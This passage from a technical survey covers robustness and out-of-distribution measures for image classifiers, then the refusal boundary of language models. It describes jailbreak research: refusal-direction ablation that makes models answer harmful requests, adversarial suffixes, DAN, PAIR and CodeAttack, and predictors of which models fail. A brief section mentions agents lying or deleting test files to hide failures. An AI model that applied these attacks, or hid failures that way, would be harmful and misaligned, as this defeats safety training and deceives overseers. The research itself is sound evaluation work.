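Noise tests need no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect them. Ford and colleagues used them to distinguish defences that worked from those that had only made gradients vanish. The formula doesn't cover corruptions such as blur or fog.

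### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a measure meant to cover both attacks and such corruptions. They draw a straight line from an image to an adversarial version of it, and measure the length over which the probability of the original category exceeds that of the adversarial version's category by between 0 and 0.75. Boundary thickness is this length averaged over many images. A boundary is thick when the model's confidence changes gradually along these lines.

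In one study, researchers trained several kinds of CIFAR-10 network in three ways and tested them on images with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects. Networks trained without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, had the thinnest boundaries and did worst. Networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, had the thickest boundaries and did best. The study compared only three training methods, so something other than boundary thickness could explain this ordering.

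Yang and colleagues also claim that thickness predicts robustness better than margin does. Among networks adversarially trained with different settings, thickness separated the more robust from the less robust, while average margin did not. But they couldn't compute true margins, so they approximated them along the direction of an attack. The comparison therefore shows only that thickness did better than this approximation.

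Thickness also has a weakness that margin lacks, because it depends on the scale of the logits. For a classifier with logits 2*x* + *y* and *x* + 3, a probability difference of 0.75 requires a logit gap of 1.95. The gap changes by √2 per unit of distance from the boundary, so the boundary is 1.38 thick. Multiplying both logits by ten reduces the thickness to 0.14 without moving the boundary or changing any prediction. A difference in thickness between two networks may therefore reflect only the scale of their logits.

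The researchers then tried to thicken the boundary by mixing training images with pure noise as well as with each other. Accuracy rose from 78.5% with ordinary mixup to 83.6% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and from 51.3% to 52.5% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 6.1 for CIFAR-100. Some of the 15 corruptions are themselves noise, so part of the gain may come from training on noise rather than from the thicker boundary.

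### Neighbourhood invariance

Instead of measuring a distance, one can change an input in realistic ways and count how often the answer stays the same. Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, use this count to rank models on unfamiliar data:

1. Take an input from the new data. It needs no label.
2. Make ten variants of it. For an image, these might be slightly rotated, shifted or recoloured copies. For a text, a program might corrupt some of the words and have a language model fill in plausible ones.
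3. Run the model on the original and the variants, and find the share of the eleven that get the most common answer. If eight get "cat", two "dog" and one "fox", the share is 8/11, or 0.73.
4. Average this share over the new data and rank the models by the result.

A high average means that few variants cross a decision boundary. The method requires only the model's answers, and it can also measure how stable a language model's refusals are across paraphrases of a prompt.

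Ng and colleagues tested it on 4,644 models and more than 100 pairs of training and test data. The text models predicted the star rating of product reviews, or whether one sentence follows from another. The main baseline uses familiar data to set a confidence cut-off, then predicts accuracy as the share of new inputs with confidence above it. The table shows rank correlations (τ) with actual accuracy on the new data, using the better of two versions of the baseline. The text results are for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

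| New data | Neighbourhood invariance | Confidence baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10 and similar) | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet categories, new sources | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Digits from other sources | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Reviews of other kinds of product | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Sentence pairs from other genres | 0.75 | 0.58 |

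These comparisons are mostly between models of the same type. When Ng and colleagues ranked text models of different architectures together, the confidence baseline did better.

The variants of an input have to preserve its correct answer. Flipping and cropping made the method fail on digits, with a correlation of −0.32, because a mirrored digit is often no longer a digit. The choice of variants matters more as the data become less like the training data. On pairs of sentences based on clinical notes, the correlation for RoBERTa was 0.54 with simple word-level edits and 0.01 with random word replacement.

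Invariance is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy very far from the training data. A model that gives the same answer to every input has a perfect invariance of 1, whatever its accuracy. Ng and colleagues tested small networks trained on points near the pole of a sphere. The correlation between invariance and accuracy was high for nearby test points, fell to almost zero about 45 degrees away, and then became negative. The confidence baseline failed in almost the same way.

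### Natural shifts and agreement between models

A larger comparison, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), covers ten methods, 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets, and ranks models of different architectures together. One of the strongest competing methods measures agreement, which is how often different models give the same answer on the new inputs. It needs several models but no labels or boundary measurements.

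The rank correlations in this table are Spearman's, which compare positions in the two rankings and are usually somewhat larger than τ. The last row averages the published results over the 27 image datasets.

| New data | Neighbourhood invariance | Confidence baseline | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (artificial corruptions) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-A (chosen to fool classifiers) | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
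| RxRx1 (cells from new laboratory batches) | −0.54 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from another source) | −0.51 | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays, worst-served patient group) | −0.79 | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Average of 27 image datasets | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

None of the ten methods worked on every dataset, though most did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had relied on heavily. Neighbourhood invariance was the best of the ten on ImageNet-A, but on average it did worse than plain confidence. On the X-rays, the model with the most stable answers was usually one of the less accurate ones.

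Yu and colleagues suspect that the worst failures come from misleading patterns in the training data. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, most blond people in the training images are women. Networks learn to use gender as a cue and confidently label blond men "not blond". Small changes to such a portrait don't alter its gender cues, so the wrong answer is also stable. To test this, they split another dataset by category, which creates subgroups without a misleading pattern. Neighbourhood invariance had correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 in every subgroup.

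Any method based on distance or stability is limited because an input can be far from the boundary but on the wrong side of it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still cites neighbourhood invariance as a possible way to predict behaviour on unfamiliar data, but calls detecting such failures a significant challenge.

### High confidence far from the training data

An input can also be far from the boundary because it is unlike anything the network has seen. For the classifier with logits 2*x* + *y* and *x* + 3, moving from (1, 1) to (10, 10) raises the logit margin from 1 to 17, the confidence from 73% to above 99.9999%, and the distance to the boundary from 0.71 to 12. If all the training data lay near (1, 1), the point (10, 10) would be unfamiliar, yet it would look much safer by all three measures.

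Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost every ReLU network, confidence approaches 100% as an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. This scaling moves the input outwards along a straight line. The network has only a finite number of linear regions, so the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two categories have exactly the same rates, one logit pulls ahead of the rest without limit, which drives up the network's confidence in that category.

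Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested whether the problem appears anyway. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then brought the pixel values back into the valid range, and both networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98% of the images.

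The CIFAR-10 network was also confident on less extreme inputs. Its average confidence was 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its categories. Confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.85. When the researchers adjusted noise images to raise the network's confidence, the AUROC for separating them from real photographs was 0.035, meaning that the network was more confident on almost all of the noise than on the photographs.

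Hein and colleagues trained new networks to have low confidence on noise, including noise adjusted in this way. For the CIFAR-10 network, this raised the AUROC to 0.98 on house numbers and 0.999 on the adjusted noise. The training made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images. The theorem still applied to the new network, which reached 99.9% confidence once the noise was multiplied by about 45. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra category to the network itself, whose probability comes to dominate far from the data, and proves that confidence in the original categories can't grow without limit as a result.

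### Detecting unfamiliar inputs from their distance to the boundary

A detector can instead correct for this effect. In *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, Liu and Qin (2023) measure distances to decision boundaries in the space of features that enter a network's last layer. That layer is linear, so they can use the exact formula for linear classifiers. They average the distances over all the rival categories.

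Familiar images tended to be farther from the boundaries than unfamiliar ones, but the two groups overlapped. In both groups, the distance to the boundaries grew with the distance from the average of the training features. Liu and Qin's detector, fDBD, therefore divides the first distance by the second, and a lower score means an image is more likely to be unfamiliar. For example, if a familiar image is 4 from the boundaries on average and 5 from the training average, its score is 0.8. An unfamiliar image that is 5 from the boundaries and 10 from the training average scores 0.5, so it looks riskier than the familiar image even though it is farther from the boundaries.

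The division stops an image from scoring as safer just because its features are far out, but it doesn't make the image score as riskier either. If the features move ten times farther out in the same direction, both distances grow about tenfold and the score hardly changes.

Density-based detectors treat distance from the training data as a warning sign. One measures the distance from a new image to its nearest training examples in feature space. Another, the Mahalanobis detector, fits Gaussian distributions to the training features and measures how far the image lies from them. Liu and Qin compared the two on a CIFAR-10 network, using house numbers, two collections of scenes and one of textures as the unfamiliar images. The share missed is the percentage of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

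| Detector | Average AUROC | Unfamiliar images missed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.90 | 61% | 0.53 ms |
| Mahalanobis | 0.87 | 36% | 2.83 ms |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.94 | 34% | 1.95 ms |
| fDBD | 0.94 | 31% | 0.53 ms |

On this test, distance to the boundary was as informative as distance to the training data, and computing it added no measurable time. How the network was trained mattered more than which distance was used. When training also pulled images of the same category together, fDBD and nearest neighbours both reached about 0.98.

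The ranking of detectors changes with the network and the data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many of them on four image collections, grouping the unfamiliar data by how much they differed from the training images. On convolutional networks, margin-based scores did best when the difference was small, and scores such as fDBD became more competitive as it grew. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an image's features lay outside the directions in which the training features vary. Simple scores based on the model's probabilities were best at catching ordinary misclassifications on both types of network.

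Part of the explanation is how tightly each category's features cluster. Boundary-based detectors did better when the clusters were tight and lined up with the weights of the last layer. Ngnawé and colleagues had warned that such clustering could make the logit margin useless for finding fragile inputs, so a network that suits boundary-based detectors may not suit that task.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of this clustering, all taken on the training data, to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a network. They fitted the predictor on one architecture and tested it on another. They scored each shortlist by its best detector, and the shortfall from the best available detector was 55% to 80% smaller than when the strongest single detector was used everywhere. This scoring somewhat overstates the shortlist's usefulness, because a user without examples of the unfamiliar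 data wouldn't know which detector to pick from it.

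## The boundary between refusing and complying in language models

A trained image classifier has a decision boundary because its logits assign every input to a category. A language model answers a request with text, and nothing in the model labels that text as a refusal or as compliance. Its refusal boundary, the set of prompts at which it is as likely to refuse as to comply, therefore depends on which judge the evaluator uses to label responses, how the evaluator handles randomness in those responses, and how the evaluator measures the distance between two prompts.

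### Choosing a judge

The simplest judge searches each response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a response without any of them as compliance. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) adds a second judge, a language model that classifies each response as harmful or harmless. The paper uses both because a response can lack the stock phrases and still be incoherent or harmless.

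Keyword matching and language model judges can disagree almost completely about whether an attack succeeded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three models. Attacks that use languages with little training data averaged a success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a language model judge. Keyword lists probably miss many refusals in such languages, and they count nonsense as success.

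The choice of judge can also change which of two models looks more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Even a model trained to recognise refusals can mislabel many responses to jailbreak prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used one in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* to label the responses of their small language models. By its labels, the small models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts 53% of the time. After the researchers checked a sample by hand and corrected for the labelling errors, the estimate fell to 28%. Many prompts that seemed to be on the complying side of the boundary may therefore have been on the refusing side.

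### One prompt, many responses

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its softmax probability. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely token. At higher temperatures, a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next, so each prompt has a refusal rate instead of a fixed answer.

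*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often repeated runs of the same prompt gave different results in models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing a prompt with one response gave the same verdict as testing it with several 92.5% of the time.

Where the boundary lies also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time, which puts the prompt well on the refusing side of a boundary set at 50%. If attempts are independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4% chance of getting at least one compliant response. If we instead define the boundary as the point where 100 attempts have an even chance of producing at least one compliant response, it lies at a compliance rate of 0.7% per attempt.

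Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unmodified request. The success rate was 100% under keyword matching and 50% under the language model judge. By this rule, at least half of the requests were on the complying side before any attack, so it makes no sense to ask how far an attack would have to move them.

### Measuring the distance between prompts

A third choice is the space in which to measure distance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) makes it part of the definition of robustness, which requires a set of inputs, a set of outputs and a family of permitted changes. For images, the usual permitted change is a limit on how much each pixel can shift. Text offers several possibilities:

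- **Tokens.** The distance is the number of tokens that someone has to replace, insert or delete. "Which mushrooms are safe to eat?" and "Which mushrooms are deadly to eat?" are one word apart but mean very different things, whereas a translation can change every token and keep the meaning.
- **Embeddings.** A model first converts each token to a fixed list of numbers, its embedding. Ordinary norms such as ℓ2 apply to these lists.
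- **Activations.** These are the values inside the network as it processes the prompt. They reflect context, but distances differ from layer to layer.
- **Paraphrases.** Two prompts are close if they ask for the same thing in different words. Someone then has to decide when two prompts mean the same.

Token embeddings seem to be the closest equivalent to pixels in a language model, but they have large gaps between them. Suppose a model has only three tokens, with embeddings at 0, 3 and 7 on a line. It refuses the token at 0 and would comply with anything above 0.5. The boundary is 0.5 away, but the nearest token on the other side is 3 away, six times as far. If the model complied only between 0.5 and 2, it would refuse all three tokens, even though the boundary would still be 0.5 away. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but almost every small step still leads to a point that matches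 no token. A small margin in embedding space therefore doesn't show that a small change to the text will change whether the model refuses.

Searching over real text avoids this problem but is much harder, because an attack on text has to jump between tokens, while an attack on an image classifier can follow the gradient in small steps. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reported that automated attacks still did worse than human jailbreakers and often failed even against undefended models. A strong attack gives a fairly tight upper limit on the margin for images, but the limit may be very loose for text, so a failed search is weak evidence that no jailbreak is nearby.

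A successful jailbreak doesn't have to be close to the original request, either. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, point out that it can have any format and length. It may wrap the request in a role-play, encode it, translate it or spread it over several turns of conversation. An attacker only needs the model to provide the harmful content, so there is no practical reason to limit how much the text may change. In image tests, there is at least a reason for the limit, since the altered picture should look the same to a person.

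Kumar and Ahuja compared a model's activations on jailbreaks with its activations on the original requests. Because the two texts had different lengths, the researchers repeated or skipped tokens of the original until the lengths matched. They then replaced parts of the jailbreak's activations with the corresponding parts from the original request. Each replacement changed one concept at one token, and they continued until the model's first output token matched that of its original refusal. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this took about six replacements on average.

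A jailbreak that looks nothing like the original request can therefore be a few internal changes away from a refusal. Six changes can still be a long distance, because each can be large. The procedure also needs the original request to determine what to change. Kumar and Ahuja replaced activations with ones from a real prompt because adding a large step in some direction can produce activations that no real text would cause, and the output may then be nonsense.

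### Lying and misconduct over long tasks

Refusal is one of the easier behaviours to define a boundary for, because a judge can usually recognise a refusal by reading it. Lying is harder, because a wrong date reads the same whether the model is lying or mistaken. A judge would have to know what information the model had and whether it used that information to mislead. Until someone specifies how to determine this, outputs can't be labelled as honest or dishonest, and the boundary between them can't be defined.

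For misconduct over a long task, it also isn't clear what a small change to the input would be. A software agent may take hundreds of steps, and each step changes the files and messages it sees next. Deleting a test file can be routine maintenance or a way to hide a failure, depending on the instructions and on what happened earlier, so the input is the whole history of the task, including the parts the agent produced. Random differences early on can lead to entirely different histories.

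*Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, traces much of the difficulty to the models' general purpose. Unlike an image classifier, a language model has no single well-defined task to protect. Researchers can still define a boundary for a narrow behaviour, such as whether an agent sends a password to an outside address, but the margin from that boundary would not help predict other kinds of misconduct.

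### The refusal direction as a margin

Most geometric work on refusal measures prompts by their activations. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group. The refusal direction is the first average minus the second:

**r** = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

They computed this difference at every layer, for each of the last few token positions before the response starts, and kept the direction that best controlled refusal on other prompts. Removing the activations' component along this direction made models answer harmful requests they had refused. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request for three benefits of yoga. This worked on 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the direction affects refusal and isn't just correlated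 with it.

The projection of a prompt is how far its activation lies along this direction. Suppose each activation has two values, and the average is (5, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). A prompt with activation (4, 2) has a projection of 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, compared with 5.8 for the harmful average and 0.8 for the harmless average.

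If the model refused whenever the projection exceeded 3.3, the halfway point, the refusal boundary would be flat in activation space and this prompt's margin would be 4.4 − 3.3 = 1.1, calculated as for a linear classifier. But the projection is only a margin-like score, because the direction comes from prompts that people labelled harmful or harmless, not from prompts that the model refused or answered, and the real boundary may not be flat or perpendicular to that direction.

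Chang and colleagues tested how well a prompt's projection tracks refusal. In twelve models with a billion parameters each, they sampled 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared the prompt's projection with its non-refusal rate. The models refused jailbreaks with lower projections less often. After they corrected for sampling noise, the correlation within each model was between −0.78 and −0.55, so the projection accounted for about 30% to 61% of the variation in non-refusal rates.

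They also shifted the projection directly in one model while it generated its responses. The unit was one standard deviation of the model's projections across prompts:

| Shift along the refusal direction | Average non-refusal rate |
|---|---|
| −2 standard deviations | 74% |
| None | 48% |
| +2 standard deviations | 21% |

Chang and colleagues call this "a slope, not a step". The non-refusal rates of most individual prompts seem to have changed a little, which suggests a wide zone of intermediate refusal rates instead of a sharp boundary. After a shift of half a standard deviation, these rates still correlated at 0.99 with the original ones, and the correlation would have been much lower if a few hundred prompts had flipped outright. The average alone couldn't show this, because an average over thousands of prompts would slope gently even if every prompt flipped abruptly at its own point.

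The score also depends on where in the network it is measured. Chang and colleagues started from models that other researchers had pretrained on the same data with different random seeds. After the same safety training, these models refused somewhat different prompts. Chang and colleagues then paired the models and replaced one model's projection on each prompt with the other's. At the last token of a late layer, this closed about half of the gap between the pair's agreement and that of near-identical models. One token earlier and two layers down, it closed only about 3% of the gap on average. The correlations of −0.78 to −0.55 come from that second location, so a projection can track refusal well at a point where changing it does little to make one model refuse like another.

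### More than one direction

Several studies suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, so a single projection may not be enough. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for sets of perpendicular directions where any positive mixture of the directions would control refusal. It found sets of up to five directions in all the models it tested. A prompt can have a low projection onto one of these directions and a high projection onto another, so a score based only on the first could make the prompt look closer to compliance than it is.

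The direction associated with refusal also varies with the reason for refusing. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of prompt that call for a refusal or some other form of non-compliance, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, which means an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and some pairs were close to right angles.

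However, when Joad and colleagues pushed a model along any one of these directions, the effect was nearly the same. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. The effects differed more when a direction was removed. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. One direction can therefore be enough to make a model refuse more without containing all the information that leads it to refuse.

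For predicting jailbreaks, the most awkward finding is that a model can represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *HARC* (2026) measured both at the end of the prompt for three known attacks:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a role-play as an unrestricted assistant | Intact | Suppressed |
| PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request | Driven below zero | Active |
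| CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task | Suppressed | Suppressed |

A low refusal projection would correctly mark DAN and CodeAttack prompts as likely to succeed. PAIR prompts can succeed while the refusal signal is still active, so this measure would make them look safe. For DAN and PAIR, both signals were strong again once the model had begun to answer, but it continued to comply. Measurements at the end of the prompt and during the response can therefore give opposite impressions.

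Kumar and Ahuja also found that the explanation for a jailbreak's success varies from case to case. In one successful role-play jailbreak on the Llama model, strengthening an internal concept associated with harmful requests and weakening another associated with harmless programming questions was enough to restore the refusal. They argue for explaining each jailbreak separately because different strategies and types of harmful request may depend on different concepts.

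### Which requests does an attack break?

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether the refusal projection predicts jailbreaks. The researchers studied adversarial suffixes, short strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. A suffix made for one request often works on others, and they wanted to know which ones.

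The researchers used four small models: Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Vicuna (13 billion). For each model, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, 10,000 in all. They then paired each suffix with the 99 other requests, which gave 990,000 pairs per model. A language model judged whether each response was a successful jailbreak. A human checker agreed with its judgments on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000 responses, so judging errors are a smaller concern here than in many jailbreak studies.

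Ball and colleagues measured three quantities for each pair. In the two-value example, the request has an activation of (4, 2) and a projection of 4.4. If adding a suffix moves the activation to (2, 2.5), the projection falls to 3.1.

- The **prompt's projection** is its position along the refusal direction without the suffix, here 4.4.
- The **suffix push** is how far the suffix lowers the projection, here 4.4 − 3.1 = 1.3.
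- The **sideways shift** is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction, here 1.6.

If the projection works like a margin, the first quantity is the starting distance from the boundary and the second is the size of the step towards it.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). They allowed for some requests being easier to break, and some suffixes being stronger, for reasons the three quantities don't cover. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the logarithm of the odds when a quantity rises by one standard deviation. The second column comes from a regression on the prompt's projection alone, and the rest from a regression on all three quantities and their interactions. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.

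| Model | Prompt's projection, alone | Prompt's projection | Suffix push | Sideways shift | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.31* | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna | −1.54 | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 | 0.08* | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.07* | −0.18* | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

On its own, the prompt's projection was a significant predictor only for Vicuna. The regression with all three quantities explained 19% to 69% of the variance, and the suffix push had the largest coefficient in every model except Vicuna.

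Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change. For Llama 2, a prompt projection one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of success by *e*^(−1.38), or about 0.25. A suffix push one standard deviation larger multiplies them by *e*^(3.61), or about 37, which would raise a 1% chance of success to about 27%. But success was rare on Llama 2. The regression estimate for a typical pair is about 0.06%, and the same increase in push raises it only to about 2%.

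For Qwen and Llama 2, the prompt's projection matters only when the regression includes the push. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose two requests start at projections of 4 and 6, and a suffix moves both to 1. The model then treats them alike, so the starting projection alone predicts nothing. But the pushes were 3 and 5, and subtracting each push from its start gives the end point. In the regressions for these two models, a higher start lowered the odds and a larger push raised them, as one would expect if the end point matters most.

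This fits the results of Chang and colleagues, who found a clear relationship when they measured the projection of the complete jailbreak prompt. Both studies suggest that the refusal direction can help identify where an attack has moved a prompt, but neither shows that the bare request can be used to predict how easily an attack will move it.

The strong predictor has limited use because measuring the push requires running the model on the request with the suffix attached, so the attack must already exist. An evaluator who has the attack can let the model respond and read the result. The measurement could still help detect attacks as they arrive, but before an attack is written, an evaluator has only the weaker predictor, the prompt's own projection.

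The failure of the prompt's projection in three models isn't conclusive, because the 990,000 pairs contain only 100 different requests, and so at most 100 different values of the projection. A sample that small could miss a modest effect. The explained variance may also overstate how well the method predicts, because Ball and colleagues fitted the regressions to outcomes they already had and did not report how well the same formulas predict outcomes for new requests or suffixes. The experiment also covers only one family of attacks on small models, and other jailbreaks may work differently, as PAIR does.

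The results support studying this problem in the space of activations rather than meaning. Ball and colleagues also tested whether a suffix works better on requests similar to the one it came from. Similarity explained less than 5% of the variance in every model, whether they measured it with the model's own activations or with a separate program that compares sentences.

### Consistency across paraphrases

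An evaluator can also study the refusal boundary without attacks or access to activations, by checking whether a model treats different wordings of a request alike. If it answers one wording and refuses another, the boundary must run between them. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) calls this inconsistency semantic confusion and measures it on harmless prompts that look somewhat risky.

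The researchers started from 2,000 prompts and generated five paraphrases of each, about 10,000 in total. Automatic filters checked that each paraphrase kept a similar meaning, changed the wording and remained harmless. They ran each model at temperature 0 and used stock phrases to label its responses as refusals or acceptances.

For every refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted, and scored each pair on three differences. Token drift is how much the embeddings of the tokens differ. Probability shift is how much the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens differ. Perplexity contrast compares how surprising the model finds each prompt as a whole. The pair's score is 0.4 times the first, plus 0.1 times the second, plus 0.5 times the third, and a prompt's score is the average over its five pairs. Three metrics summarise these scores for a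 model:

- The **Confusion Index** is the average score over all refused prompts.
- The **Confusion Rate** is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75, which Anonto and colleagues treat as severe confusion.
- The **Confusion Depth** is the standard deviation of the scores, which shows how much they vary between refused prompts.

Two models with almost the same refusal rate came out very differently:

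| Model | Prompts refused | Refusal rate | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 499 | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% | 0.038 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 500 | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% | 0.034 |

By this measure, 204 of Mistral's refusals were severely inconsistent with how it treated similar prompts, compared with two of Qwen's. The two models would score equally well on a test that only counts refusals.

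The hundredfold gap, however, depends heavily on the threshold. The models' average scores differ by only 0.067, and the threshold of 0.75 lies just above Mistral's average but more than two standard deviations above Qwen's. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.65 would have given confusion rates of about 99% for Mistral and 72% for Qwen. Anonto and colleagues chose the threshold and the three weights by trying many combinations, so the contrast needs confirmation on other prompts.

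A higher score also may not indicate a more contradictory refusal. A refusal seems most contradictory when the model accepts a nearly identical prompt, but all three differences tend to grow as two prompts become less alike. A high score may therefore mean that the accepted prompts weren't very close. Measuring neighbourhood invariance over paraphrases of each prompt would be more direct.

Anonto and colleagues also conclude from the Mistral 7B results that refusals of risky-looking prompts are more coherent than refusals of safe paraphrases. But among close paraphrases with little shared wording, the confusion rate was 28% for high-risk prompts (five of only 18 refusals) and 27% for low-risk ones (three of only 11). The rates near 60% came from groups that shared more wording with the original prompts, so shared wording may explain the difference better than risk does.

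The study did not test whether semantic confusion predicts jailbreaks. A model with an irregular boundary around harmless prompts might also comply with some wordings of harmful requests. But it could also be inconsistent about harmless prompts and still refuse every wording of a harmful request. To find out, researchers would have to measure confusion on one set of prompts and then attack the same models with another set.

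## Predicting which models are easily jailbroken

The refusal projection and the paraphrase scores describe individual prompts. A developer choosing between models, or between a hundred configurations of one model, needs to know which will fail most often. The direct way to find out is to run a large set of attacks on each. The main shortcuts use statistics of the models' responses rather than measurements of a refusal boundary.

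### A map of models

Helm and colleagues start from the idea that models that respond alike tend to fail alike. Their method has five steps:

1. Send the same prompts, called probes, to every model.
2. Use a separate embedding program to turn each response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. For each pair of models, add up the squared differences between their lists over all the probes, divide by the number of probes and take the square root. The result is the distance between the two models.
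4. Place the models as points on a map with a few dimensions, usually eight, so that distances on the map match the calculated ones as closely as possible.
5. Place a new model on the same map and predict its attack success rate from the known rates of the models near it.

Suppose the embedding program turns every refusal into (0, 1) and every compliant answer into (1, 0). Given two probes, model A refuses both, B refuses one and C refuses neither. A and C are 1.41 apart, and B is 1 away from each. If attacks succeed 10% of the time on A and 70% on C, the predicted rate for B is 40%.

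Helm and colleagues collected responses from 82 models to 2,622 probes, which were the final messages of multi-turn jailbreak attempts plus some harmless prompts in a similar style. They left three models out of the predictions because their responses were incomplete. They split the other 79 at random into 50 with known success rates and 29 to predict, and repeated this 200 times. They placed each new model using 1 to 100 probes, and compared its predicted success rate with its measured rate on all 2,622.

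One task was to identify the quarter of models most susceptible to jailbreaks. With 50 probes, the map alone reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.87, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing. Combining the map with the success rate observed on those 50 probes raised the area to 0.94.

The observed rate had 84% of the weight in that combination. Adding the map to the observed rate reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by only 0.3 percentage points. The map helps more when there are very few probes. With five, the observed rate can only be a multiple of 20%, and its standard error can be as high as 22 points. Adding the map cut the average error by 5.2 points with five probes and by 2.4 points with ten.

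Running all 2,622 probes would cost less than $2 per model, based on another part of the study in which about 1.5 million model calls cost about $1,000. Using only 50 probes saves 98% of that, which matters more to a developer with many configurations to check. Helm and colleagues tested this case by giving Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 100 different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the conversation. Attack success rates ranged from 22% to 80%. The combined method identified the most susceptible quarter with an area of 0.73 using ten probes and 0.86 using 50.

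The attack success rates depend on which judge scores the responses. On a subset of the probes, keyword matching counted 51% of responses as successful attacks, while a language model judge counted 23%. The two judges ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87, so the predicted ranking is more trustworthy than the predicted rates. The probes were fixed in advance, so the predictions don't cover adaptive attacks.

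The map's geometry describes how models differ from one another, not the shape of any one model's decision boundary. Two models that refuse every probe in the same words occupy the same point on the map, even if changing one word would make one of them comply and no rewording would make the other do so. Harmless probes also predicted attack success about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. The map therefore seems to capture how a model responds in general rather than where its refusal boundary lies.

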